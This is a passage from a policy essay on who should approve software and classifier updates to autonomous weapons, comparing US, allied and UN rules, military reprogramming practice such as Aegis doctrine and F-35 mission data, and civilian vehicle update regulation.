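| Orders crews to load it | Commander | Commander, after senior approval | Commander |

A navy that followed the table could still be unsure who had approved change C. The programme manager might accept the general risk that the classifier will misidentify gulls, and the commander might choose to load it off a coast full of them. Even if both did their jobs, neither would have decided that the risk of using the gun with that classifier off that coast was acceptable.

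The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require the Pentagon to identify one "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements, who would be legally accountable however much the AI contributed. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain who exercises operational or administrative command over the weapon. For the patrol boats, that would probably be an admiral with many other fleets. The public would know whom to blame, even though the admiral could not plausibly keep track of which version of the classifier each boat was carrying.

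The bill would also either prohibit B or change who could allow it, depending on how it is read. Under the bill, an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. The provision covers classes and types of target as well as individual ones. On one reading, an operator could satisfy it by selecting "attack drones" before the link dropped, so the decision about B would pass in part to the operator on duty. On a stricter reading, every drone would need its own selection, and B would be unlawful no matter who signed it. For weapons that need senior review, the bill would require a new review whenever any of the five things that the directive compares "materially differ". It drops the directive's condition that the change must also fall outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the three officials would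 probably review more updates. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

### Britain, France and Australia

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for whether their organisation's AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. These officers are easier to identify than anyone in the American table. But someone responsible for all of an organisation's AI could hardly examine a monthly retraining of one classifier, so other people would still have to judge individual updates.

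In its 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the French defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these partly by their ability to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, especially the rules for engaging targets. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, subject to safeguards that keep them under military command. On that reasoning, an engineer could write a rule such as the one in change B and a tester could check it, but only the command would have the authority to decide that the boats should follow it.

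Australia spreads control across several stages instead of relying on one approver. Its 2019 working paper for the UN talks describes a "system of control" that runs from legal review and design, through testing, training and the choice of weapon for a mission, to evaluation after use. Each stage limits what the weapon can do at the next. The paper covers control over weapons in general, but updates could be handled in the same system by sending each one back to the earliest stage it affects. For the boats, change A would go back to mission planning, change B to legal review and change C to testing. This approach has the same weakness as the American table, since a mistake can pass through several stages while everyone assumes that someone at another stage has dealt with it.

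### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible new instrument. Under its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states would ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

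That would rule out a patrol boat that enlarged its own patrol area. It would not affect changes A, B and C, which people decide on and crews load. The term "human intervention" does not specify who must intervene, so it could mean an admiral, a programmer or the newest member of the crew.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a few participants objected that AI systems are continuously updated and wanted the text to specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support. Some were also uneasy about the word "significantly", with good reason, since a system that moved its own boundary by a hundred metres a day could stay below almost any threshold for a while. A few said the text should make legal reviews, testing and training obligations rather than recommendations.

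Other states, including Türkiye, wanted less. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye recorded its understanding that references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. The December wording may have changed since then, because the conference documents listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) include a newer draft of 5 June 2026 and a final report, a revised draft of which was still circulating on 3 September. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of an instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding.

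The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not settle that either. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. States will therefore probably keep deciding for themselves who approves an update until at least late 2028.

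### New offices and a proposed command

The powers of the US officials in the table may soon change. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and ranks below only the two of them on drone acquisition. Military Times reports that this office decides whether a weapon advances through development and can stop any system from reaching the field. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports that the office also has authority over autonomy, AI and swarming software, and sets joint technical standards. The services keep the largest programmes, and The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* notes that the navy also keeps its medium uncrewed surface vessel. A fleet of small patrol boats would probably come under the new office.

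It is less clear whether the office could stop an update. Directive 3000.09 defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use. The patrol boats are already in use, so loading a new classifier may not count as fielding. A version that differed enough to need senior review would count, because the directive treats it as being fielded again. On that reading, the portfolio manager could block B but perhaps not C, although C might do more harm if it went wrong.

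The navy then set up its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, according to its announcement in Seapower, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). The manager is meant to integrate development, requirements and acquisition across the department. A programme office for patrol boats could have two portfolio managers above it, one in the navy and one in the Pentagon, with similar titles and overlapping work.

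Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set two deadlines in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the command's approved mission includes integrating the joint force and industry "to operationalize adaptation". A command with that mission would want frequent updates to its autonomous systems.

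None of the published documents or accounts of the plan identifies who will approve those updates. According to the National Law Review, the portfolio manager would handle technology development and developmental testing, a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment, and the services would do most of the buying. An update could pass through all three. The army has also ordered the creation of its own autonomy command and given an acquisition executive centralised authority over its autonomous systems, so the services may end up with different approvers for similar changes.

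The new command's legal basis is also disputed. According to the National Law Review, the president could establish it under existing law if Congress receives notice within 60 days, and only its special budget and buying powers might need legislation. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. Under the November memo, if Congress does nothing, the defence secretary would delegate whatever authority is available. Power over updates could therefore be granted through an internal delegation that the public never sees.

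A competing Senate proposal, Section 917 of the Armed Services Committee's defence bill, would let the Pentagon establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and career fields but more limited buying powers than Hegseth has described. According to the bill summary on PolicyRisk, the officer in charge of the command would be mainly responsible for operational testing of these systems and could also buy some test equipment and prototypes. The House bill has no such provision, and the final law may omit it.

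Section 917 would place the main operational tests inside a command that exists to promote these systems. The same Senate bill would have the Pentagon's test director ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected. If the commander's testers cleared change C and the director's testers did not, someone would have to decide whose result counted. The final bill should settle that, preferably in the director's favour for anything that affects safety.

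Directive 3000.09 sets a precedent for combining the roles. It gives the commander of Special Operations Command the same duties as the service secretaries to test changes, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for senior review. The same officer is a combatant commander, and may not use a weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover without approval. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for the new command too. But the directive names Special Operations Command specifically, so the Pentagon would have to amend it or delegate the duties separately before the new commander could hold them.

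### Four possible approvers

Change C is the hardest of the three to assign to an approver, because it needs no senior review but could still make the gun fire at the wrong things. A theatre commander, the programme office, a central command and an independent tester could each plausibly approve it. The table gives a rough comparison of these four.

| | Theatre commander | Programme office | Central command | Independent tester |
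|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Days | Slower as more fleets join | Weeks, with present staff |
| Local knowledge | Strongest | Second-hand | Can compare theatres | Limited to test conditions |
| Technical knowledge | Weak | Strongest | Depends on whom it recruits | Strong on behaviour, weaker on design |
| Independence | Wants the capability now | Judges its own work | Exists to promote these systems | Strongest |
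| Accountability | Answers for the operation | Answers for the product | One prominent officer, far from the patrol | Answers for the evidence |

The argument for making the theatre commander the approver is that an update can be good in one place and bad in another. Someone in the theatre knows, for example, that the boats will pass a gull colony, and that the new drone sank two boats last week. West and Strasiser make a similar case about choosing systems in a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk. They want each theatre to "build its own mix" because the Pacific and Europe need different systems. The same reasoning applies to updates. The commander also has to deal with the consequences of waiting, which a distant reviewer may underrate.

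A theatre commander cannot tell from patrols alone whether a retrained classifier has become worse at something rare. Separate approvals would also gradually leave the theatres running different classifiers. Suppose the Pacific and European boats start with the same classifier and each theatre approves its own retraining every month. After a year, each version has been retrained twelve times and the two have diverged. The programme office can learn little about one version by testing the other, and it has to maintain both. This divergence hardly matters for change A, since patrol areas are supposed to differ from place to place.

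The programme office is much better placed to judge the classifier. It holds the baseline, the test data and the simulators, and it can tell whether the engineers changed anything else in the same build. It may also already accept many of the lower safety risks. But the people who approve the retraining may be the ones who ordered it, while Hegseth is pressing the department to deliver quickly and the Government Accountability Office has warned about the results. An office that depends on its contractor for technical advice is an even weaker approver, because its expertise is partly the contractor's.

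A central command would be best able to spot faults that appear in more than one theatre. If boats in the Pacific began firing at birds, it could stop the same classifier from being sent to Europe the next day. It could also afford specialists that a single theatre could not. Congress would also know which officer to question.

The main problem is the number of updates. If a hundred fleets each wanted one update a week, the command would have to make 5,200 decisions a year, or about 20 every working day. The commander would delegate nearly all of them, so the actual approver would be a staff officer unknown outside the command. That may be acceptable, but it would remove much of the accountability that made the arrangement attractive. The command would do better to approve only the updates that several theatres share.

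An independent tester has the least reason to want an update to pass. This is especially useful for guarding against slow decline across updates, because the tester can insist on comparing each one with the baseline. With 30 civilian posts, the Pentagon's test office could not do this for every weapon even if it had the authority, though the lack of capacity could be fixed with more money.

The test office would also be less independent if it approved updates. If it had allowed change C and later tests found a fault, it would have its own decision to defend. It would also have a reason to refuse too often, because testers are not blamed when boats sink for lack of an update. It is safer to let the office block updates than approve them, particularly if it can do so only when a critical safety feature has become worse than in the baseline.

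For change C, the programme office therefore looks like the best approver, provided that someone outside the office has run the tests and can block approval. The theatre commander should then decide which boats carry the classifier and where. This takes longer, adds a signature and makes it easier for each party to blame another after an accident. To limit blame-shifting, the programme manager's approval should state the conditions in which it holds, such as a maximum density of birds, and the commander should answer for any patrol outside them.

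Congress can check only part of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver of Directive 3000.09 and, within 30 days, of any change to it. The Pentagon must also report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The requirements the Service describes do not include separate notice of a routine update to an exempt weapon. Congress would probably learn of a waiver for change B, but it might learn of change C only after the boats had fired on the wrong target.

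## Delegating routine changes to commanders

If the programme office had to approve every new patrol area, it would spend much of its time reviewing areas that the commander knows better. Armed forces faced this problem long before machine learning. Jammers, radar warning receivers and ship defences all depend on information about the enemy that goes out of date as the enemy adapts, so crews have been loading new data into them between missions for decades. Specialists usually set the limits on what the equipment can do, and commanders choose how it behaves within those limits on the next mission.

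### Reprogramming against new enemy signals

A radar warning receiver compares each signal it picks up with a stored library of known radars. If an enemy changes how a missile radar transmits, the receiver may no longer recognise it. The usual remedy is a new library, which is part of the aircraft's mission data. The receiver's software, which the US Air Force calls the operational flight program, can often stay as it is.

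The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual that air force units must follow, divides the work into four steps:

1. Somebody detects a change. Analysts at the 453rd Electronic Warfare Squadron look for signals whose characteristics fall outside the known limits, and aircrew report equipment that behaved oddly. At Beale, a base for the U-2 spy plane, the U.S. Air Force has a designated contact who reads these reports and helps to draft requests for changes.
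2. A reprogramming centre works out how the new signal affects the equipment. With the command responsible for the aircraft, it decides whether to do nothing, change tactics, reprogram, alter the hardware or buy new hardware. Meanwhile it recommends interim tactics to the units.
3. If reprogramming is the answer, the centre writes the new data and tests it in a laboratory, and in flight if necessary. The managers of each aircraft type evaluate the software too. The centre then recommends the change to the command and describes the effects of installing it and of leaving it out.
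4. The command's operations directorate authorises the load. Units install the data and report back within 72 hours of finishing.

The message in the last step is "authorization, not direction, to load software". An electronic warfare officer advises the unit's commander, who makes the final decision on which version to load, although a higher authority can order a load. A command may also issue a standing authorisation, so that units can load new data as soon as the centre's instructions arrive. This resembles a pre-approved range, a set of changes approved in advance, within stated limits and with stated tests. The manual does not specify what limits a standing authorisation must set.

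Three levels of urgency determine how fast everyone works:

| Level | Typical reason | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The problem could kill someone, destroy equipment or seriously threaten national security | The centre works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours |
| Urgent | The problem could injure someone or seriously threaten the mission | Units receive the change within 72 hours, unless the command and the centre agree otherwise |
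| Routine | The equipment has minor faults that endanger nobody | The change joins a scheduled update |

The 24 and 72 hours start when someone validates the need for the change, so the time from the first sighting can be much longer. To save time, the centre starts work before intelligence analysts confirm that the enemy's radar has changed. An enemy could therefore provoke needless reprogramming by transmitting a signal it never meant to use in war. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a faster process that the 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron is pursuing because of the timelines it expects in wartime.

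The Department of the Air Force treats data more leniently than code. In an emergency, the centre releases mission data before checking that it works with the equipment ground crews use to load and test it, but it always makes that check for the flight program. A change to mission data alone also does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so it needs no modification proposal. The navy could not safely copy this rule for the patrol boats. Change B would let a boat fire without supervision, but because it edits a setting, which is data, the rule would not count it as a modification.

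### Mission data for the F-35

The F-35 fighter also relies on mission data files, but the pilots who need a change may be from a different country than the people who control the software. DVIDS's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* explains that the files alert pilots to threats in an area, such as radars and surface-to-air missiles, and ways to counter them. The files also help determine which threats the aircraft searches for and when, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted* (2021). Shephard Media's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens* reports that crews load a file from a portable hard drive before a flight.

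A squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes the mission data files for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. When the Americans were setting up a separate unit at Eglin for partner countries, the partners could not create mission data themselves, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. That unit now has three main laboratories. According to the U.S. Air Force's *F-35 PSC*, the one serving Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom has 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American staff. Norway and Italy share another, with 15 staff of their own and 35 Americans. The third serves all other F-35 customers and has 40 staff, all American. These figures exclude the Canadian officers whose arrival King reports in *Canada raises flag, joins international reprogramming lab team*.

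Countries with their own laboratory can do much of this work there. Australia and the United Kingdom develop, test and issue the files for their own aircraft, and Jennings (2023) reports that their laboratory lets them reprogram quickly for sovereign missions, meaning operations they decide on themselves. Italy has completed a file on its own. Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024) reports that the three countries that share a laboratory were turning it into a squadron in 2024, and that the Australian air force chief attributed the decision to the work's operational relevance.

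The partners cannot rewrite the aircraft's underlying software. GCAC News (2014), a blog summarising a USNI News report, described a Pentagon policy of never sharing the source code of any US weapon and presented the laboratories as a compromise. A partner can give the aircraft data describing a new enemy radar, but presumably cannot add a kind of response that the code does not already support.

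Critics think this leaves the partners too dependent. Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations* argues that many nations fly the aircraft while one "owns the brain", and notes that even Britain and Australia pay for a laboratory in the United States. The article's list of which laboratory serves which country differs from the US Air Force's, but it is right that a partner that falls out with Washington could lose the place where it writes its files. The arrangement does help safety, though. Because one organisation controls the code that everyone's data runs on, a fault that appears in one country's aircraft is easier to trace and fix in all of them.

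### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Crews of warships with the American Aegis defence system write some of the system's rules themselves. Montgomery (2019) explains how these "doctrine statements" work in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College. Each is an if-then rule about a track, which is an object the radar is following. The conditions can include the track's position, speed and course, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and whether it answers an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft.

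Under a hypothetical statement, Aegis would treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile and select a missile if the aircraft came within 30 kilometres, was heading for the ship faster than 300 metres a second and gave no friendly reply. The statement could leave the launch to a person or let the ship fire automatically. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), one of Montgomery's sources, describes settings that range from manual control to a mode in which Aegis fires automatically at tracks that match an active statement.

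The crew write general statements and statements for specific threats before a deployment, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. According to Scharre, crews also test the statements in advance and the captain authorises their use. Engineers define what a statement can contain and explain what the ship can do. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship manuals that covers combat systems in general, requires the manuals to describe capabilities and limitations to help crews develop doctrine.

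The navy writes a human decision into the doctrine statements, so Aegis normally works with a human in the loop, although it can work without one. A key-operated fire inhibit switch backs up these written rules and can disable the ship's vertical missile launchers whatever the statements contain. Just Security notes that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous, and a commander in a hurry could change those more easily than a physical lock.

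Rules that are easy to read can still produce behaviour their writers did not expect. Montgomery interviewed combat systems operators and found that they did not trust Aegis to engage under supervision alone, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. Their distrust is reasonable, since a crew that can switch each of twenty statements on or off has more than a million possible combinations (2^20) and will have tested only a few of them.

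A commander can also choose a permitted setting in the wrong conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system used an automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks. Montgomery recounts that in the first 30 days, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Three friendly-fire incidents occurred, two of which caused coalition casualties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and the way the system's tactics, procedures and software had changed for Iraq. Whoever approves such a mode should therefore state how much friendly air traffic the approval assumes.

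Montgomery worries more about commanders who are too cautious. Her paper opens with an invented missile attack on an Aegis destroyer whose captain has required human permission to fire. The crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Montgomery uses the story to argue that a setting chosen for a tense peacetime mission can be fatal once shooting starts. It also shows a limit of delegation, because the captain had the authority to choose a more automatic setting but would have had to do so before knowing it would be needed.

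### Changing flight software on the X-62A

Electronic warfare units and Aegis crews mostly change data and rules. The US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a modified F-16 whose AI fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, received much deeper changes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that teams had changed over 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

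The teams could accept this because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the new software being right. Safety pilots in the cockpit could take over, though DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft had also spent decades imitating other aircraft for research, so it already had protections that hand control back to a pilot when experimental software exceeds set limits. The teams tested defensive manoeuvres before attacks, and nobody fired a real weapon.

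The number of changed lines is therefore weak evidence about what an operational fleet can tolerate. If an engineer loaded a poor version on the X-62A, the pilot could take over and the engineer could fix the fault before the next flight. The patrol boats have no pilot aboard. An operator ashore does some of the same work, but only while the link is up, and a bad version would go out on forty boats with loaded guns. If the navy wants to change software as freely as the X-62A teams did, it should do so on one boat on a test range with the gun unloaded.

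### Arkin's separation of law from mission rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building the division between experts and commanders into the weapon. He described the idea in a 2007 technical report and developed it in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The robot would store constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory and apply them on every mission. It would store rules of engagement, which commanders issue for a particular operation, in short-term memory.

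Before the robot used lethal force, a component that Arkin called the ethical governor would check the proposed action against the mission rules and the legal constraints. The robot could fire only if a mission rule called for it and no legal constraint forbade it. A commander could therefore add mission rules that called for force in more situations, but none of them could permit the robot to fire where a legal constraint forbade it.

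Arkin also wanted a named person to be responsible for any change to the constraints, so that an investigator could find out who had altered what. This would help with the patrol boats, where several officials each approve part of an update. If someone shrank the no-fire zone, the boats' records would include that person's name as well as that of the officer who sent the boats out. Two-person rules and digital signatures could make these records harder to fake.

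His design lets the robot restrict itself during a mission but not give itself more freedom. If its attacks cause more damage than it predicted, it can lose the use of some weapons until people have reviewed what happened. For the boats, this would be a sensible exception to a ban on changes at sea, because a boat that stops shooting when something looks wrong risks only itself, unless someone is relying on it for protection.

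Both sets of rules, however, depend on how the robot classifies what it detects. "Never fire at a fishing boat" works only if the classifier recognises fishing boats. Change C could leave every legal constraint as the lawyers wrote it and still move some fishing boats out of L, because the new classifier labels them as something else. Locking the legal constraints therefore protects much less than it appears to, unless someone also controls changes to the classifier.

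### What changes with a learned model

The older arrangements work because experts can test the code once, over the whole range of values a commander might choose. If the software handles patrol areas correctly, the navy does not need to retest it each time somebody draws a new one. A trained person can also look up what each entry in a file means. Combinations can still go wrong, as Aegis shows, but an engineer who finds a dangerous one can usually identify the statements responsible and rewrite them.

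A retrained classifier offers neither of these advantages, because nobody can tell from the changed file how the classifier will behave. Calling it "mission data" because it arrives as a file and leaves the rest of the software unchanged would hide this difference. The navy would then be letting commanders change how the system recognises targets under a procedure designed for updating facts about them.

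*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operational ones, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. ARI therefore calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. That would be useful, but retraining changes part of the design after the contract is signed. The same argument suggests that people qualified to judge the original classifier should judge each retrained one, and commanders seldom are.

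Commanders can still ask for retraining and send in recordings of the new drone, much as aircrew report odd behaviour to a reprogramming centre. When the programme office has approved several versions, commanders can choose among them, provided each comes with a statement of the conditions in which it passed its tests. They can also go back to an earlier approved version if the new one behaves badly. In both cases they are choosing between tested versions, as a wing commander does with mission data.

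A commander might also adjust the classifier score required before the gun fires. Suppose the classifier gives every object a score from 0 to 1, and the boat treats anything above 0.90 as a drone. Raising the threshold to 0.95 means the boat shoots fewer gulls but misses more drones, and the right balance depends on the coast. This choice is ideal to delegate, but only for one version at a time, because the same score may mean something different after retraining. If 1% of gulls scored above 0.90 with the old classifier and 3% do with the new one, leaving the threshold unchanged triples the rate at which the boat mistakes gulls for drones. The programme office should state a new permitted range for the threshold with every version.

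Limits outside the model also help. A no-fire zone still works when the classifier is completely wrong, as long as the boat's position is tracked accurately. But such limits control only where and when the gun can fire. Inside the permitted area, the classifier still selects the target. The limits therefore make a bad classifier less dangerous, but they can't be used to tell whether a particular classifier is bad.

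### Rapid reprogramming

Directive 3000.09 has two requirements for rapid reprogramming, and they serve different purposes. The first is the ability to reprogram on new input data, which the navy needs when a new drone appears. Department of Defense policy requires tests of this ability for any weapon with AI. The second is the ability to correct unintended behaviour quickly. This is a condition of senior review, so it would apply to the boats only if change B ended their exemption.

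Neither demand sets a number of hours or lets anyone skip the tests that must follow a change. A navy could probably satisfy both by showing that its engineers can retrain a classifier overnight, even if approval then took a month. The directive does not limit the total time from the first sighting of the new drone to the new classifier's arrival aboard, which is the delay that matters for the boats.

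The air force's targets suggest what a limit might look like. At 200 patrols a week, the fleet makes about 29 patrols in 24 hours and 86 in 72, so a navy that met the 72-hour urgent target would still send out about 86 patrols with a classifier it knew was missing a threat. Delay can be deadly, as in 1991, when a software correction for Patriot reached Dhahran a day after the missile strike it might have helped to stop.

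Testing is likely to take longer than training, because rare errors need many trials. Suppose the navy wants to be 95% confident that the new classifier mistakes fewer than one gull in a thousand for a drone. That takes about 3,000 independent trials if the classifier makes no mistakes, and more if it makes any. Nobody can film that many gulls in a day, so the navy needs a library of recordings before the emergency starts. The computers could then run the trials in minutes, and testers could spend their time on the new drone and any odd results.

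The navy can also recommend interim tactics, as the air force does. A commander who learns that the classifier misses the new drone can move patrols away from it or pair the boats with a crewed ship. Neither step needs new software, so the commander doesn't have to wait for the tests. If the tactic works, the engineers have more time to fix the classifier.

### A division of authority for the patrol boats

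For routine changes, a workable rule is that the commander may restrict the gun at once but must ask before giving it more freedom than the tests covered. A boat that holds fire may be lost, which the commander can reasonably accept because nobody is aboard. One exception is when the boat is protecting a crewed ship. A stricter setting could then lead to deaths, so the commander should first consult whoever is responsible for that ship.

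Change A fits the rule less clearly because moving a patrol area restricts the gun in one place and loosens the restrictions on it in another. It can still be delegated if the programme office tests a range of waters in advance and the programme manager accepts the risk for the whole range. For change B, the three officials who conduct the senior review would have to set the limits, and the commander could then decide for each patrol whether to use what they had allowed.

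| | Change A: new patrol area | Change B: defending without a link | Change C: retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists prepare | A tested range of waters, and a check that rejects a patrol area without its matching no-fire zone | Test results for areas and firing times without supervision | Tested versions, each with its conditions and permitted range of scores |
| Commander decides alone | Patrol areas within the tested range, or a larger no-fire zone | Keeping the present rule or, after senior approval, using the new one on a given patrol | Which boats carry which approved version, a score within its range, or a return to an earlier approved version |
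| Commander must ask first | A smaller no-fire zone, or waters unlike those in the tests | The first use of the new rule, a longer firing time or a new area | Any retraining, a new kind of target or a score outside the range |
| Who answers | Programme office | The three senior officials | Programme office, if the independent testers do not block the change; senior officials too if the targets include people |
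| Crews report afterwards | The area and no-fire zone on each boat | Every lost link and every shot during it | The version and score on each boat, and every mistaken target |

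## Naming the approver in a civilian organisation

The person who approves changes to a taxi company's driverless cars may work for the carmaker or the government. Civilian practice follows four models, depending on the industry. A public authority approves the change, the maker approves it through a process that an authority supervises, the firm that uses the system designates one of its own people to approve it, or the maker decides alone and a regulator acts afterwards if the update turns out badly. In all four, the maker or the user first has to judge how serious the change is, and that judgment usually determines whether anyone else reviews it.

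The patrol boats' three changes have civilian counterparts. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis. Change A extends the area the taxis serve. Change B lets a taxi finish its trip if it loses the link to the remote staff who help it out of difficulties. At present it pulls over and stops. Change C installs a retrained version of the model that recognises other road users.

### Type approval for updated cars

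In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a public authority must approve a type of car before the maker may sell it, and each car sold must match the approved type. A software update can make cars already on the road differ from that type. The main international rule on such updates is *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021). The United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, does not apply it.

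The authority first examines how the maker develops, tests, records and delivers updates. It then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, which the maker needs before it can get a vehicle type approved. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, describes the work as an audit that includes interviews, which is very different from a conventional vehicle test.

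For each later update, the maker has to answer several questions itself:

- Will the update affect any system that has type approval?
- Will it add, alter or enable a function that the vehicle did not have when the authority approved it?
- Do the existing test results still cover the vehicle?
- Will it affect any other system that the vehicle needs to run safely?

If an update changes the vehicle's approved performance or documents, the maker must notify the authority, which may accept that the vehicle still complies or demand another test report. If it changes neither, the maker can release the update without asking the authority. The maker must still record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether anyone sought approval for it.

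The taxi company would have to treat change B as a software update, because the United Nations regulation counts changes to configuration parameters as updates. B also alters a function, so it should go to the authority if the approval covers what the taxi does without its link. Whether change C should go to the authority depends on whether the old test results still cover the retrained model. A careful maker would usually have to say they do not, at least until it had rerun the tests. Change A might never reach the authority unless the approval documents specify where the taxis may drive.

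This model gives the authority less control than its name suggests. A maker that retrains every month will issue 36 updates during a three-year certificate, and the authority may see none if the maker decides each time that the approval is unaffected. The authority can check the maker's compliance at any time and can withdraw the certificate, but sampling the files is an unreliable way to find mistakes. If the maker has misclassified two of the 36 updates and an auditor opens ten files at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is only about 48%. The auditor would do better to pick the files for updates where the maker changed a safety function without asking anyone.

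It can also be unclear which authority is in charge. A maker may hold its process certificate from one country and its type approval from another. Germany reported such a case in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues the UN working papers, and found that the split made it harder to assess the maker and enforce the rules. Germany wanted one authority to issue both. Britain noted that a certificate covers a company's whole organisation, so the change would have large consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. The two governments joined three others in proposing amendments in May. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval are expected to have access to the maker's register of software versions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Without access, an inspector in one country may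 be unable to check what a maker told the authority in another.

Type approval is also awkward to apply to cars that people already own, because the authority approves the type but national registration law governs the individual car. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, listed this as an open problem. Even after an authority had extended the approval, countries would need to align their laws before the maker could send the update to registered vehicles. Five years later, regulators were still discussing how to approve different software versions for new and registered cars. They have, however, updated the rules on the identification numbers that link a car's software to its approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), a notice in French, made these amendments binding from 4 June 2026.

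### Filing and approval in China

China regulates individual updates more directly. Its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025 covering cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reports that updates related to autonomous driving now require regulatory approval, partly to stop makers from using updates to conceal defects or avoid liability.

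Other accounts mention filing, which may be a much weaker requirement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry, makers must test and report on safety features and submit detailed information about updates. Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* describes an August 2025 draft from the market regulator that would bar companies from releasing an update without filing it first and from sending customers software they had not thoroughly tested.

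If an official has to agree to an update, the official shares the decision. If the maker only has to file it, the maker is still the approver, although the government has a dated record of what the company claimed. The reports are consistent if China requires approval for changes to automated driving and only a filing for lesser changes. The taxi company would then need consent for B and C, and the ministry would have to deal with every retraining that affected driving. That could slow a fleet that retrained monthly, or encourage the maker to save up its changes for one large release, which is harder to test.

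### What California approves

California regulates mainly where and how a driverless car operates. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Outside the testing programme, a manufacturer needs the California DMV to approve its application before deploying an autonomous vehicle on a public road.

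The California DMV now distinguishes between an original application, a renewal and a modification for driverless testing. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) calls the last an application to modify "operational parameters", which the maker has to support with operating data. Approval of a modification restarts the permit's two-year term, so a maker that obtained one every eighteen months would never reach a renewal date, though the department would examine new data each time.

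This procedure works well for change A, which alters where the taxis go, but badly for change C. A retrained model that drives the same streets at the same speeds doesn't change the operational parameters, so the maker might reasonably conclude that it needs no modification. The maker's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough, ought to change with the model. But the department asks for a description of how the evidence supports that argument, not all the evidence, which it considers too technical and voluminous. An official would struggle to tell from the description whether the new model was worse at spotting children.

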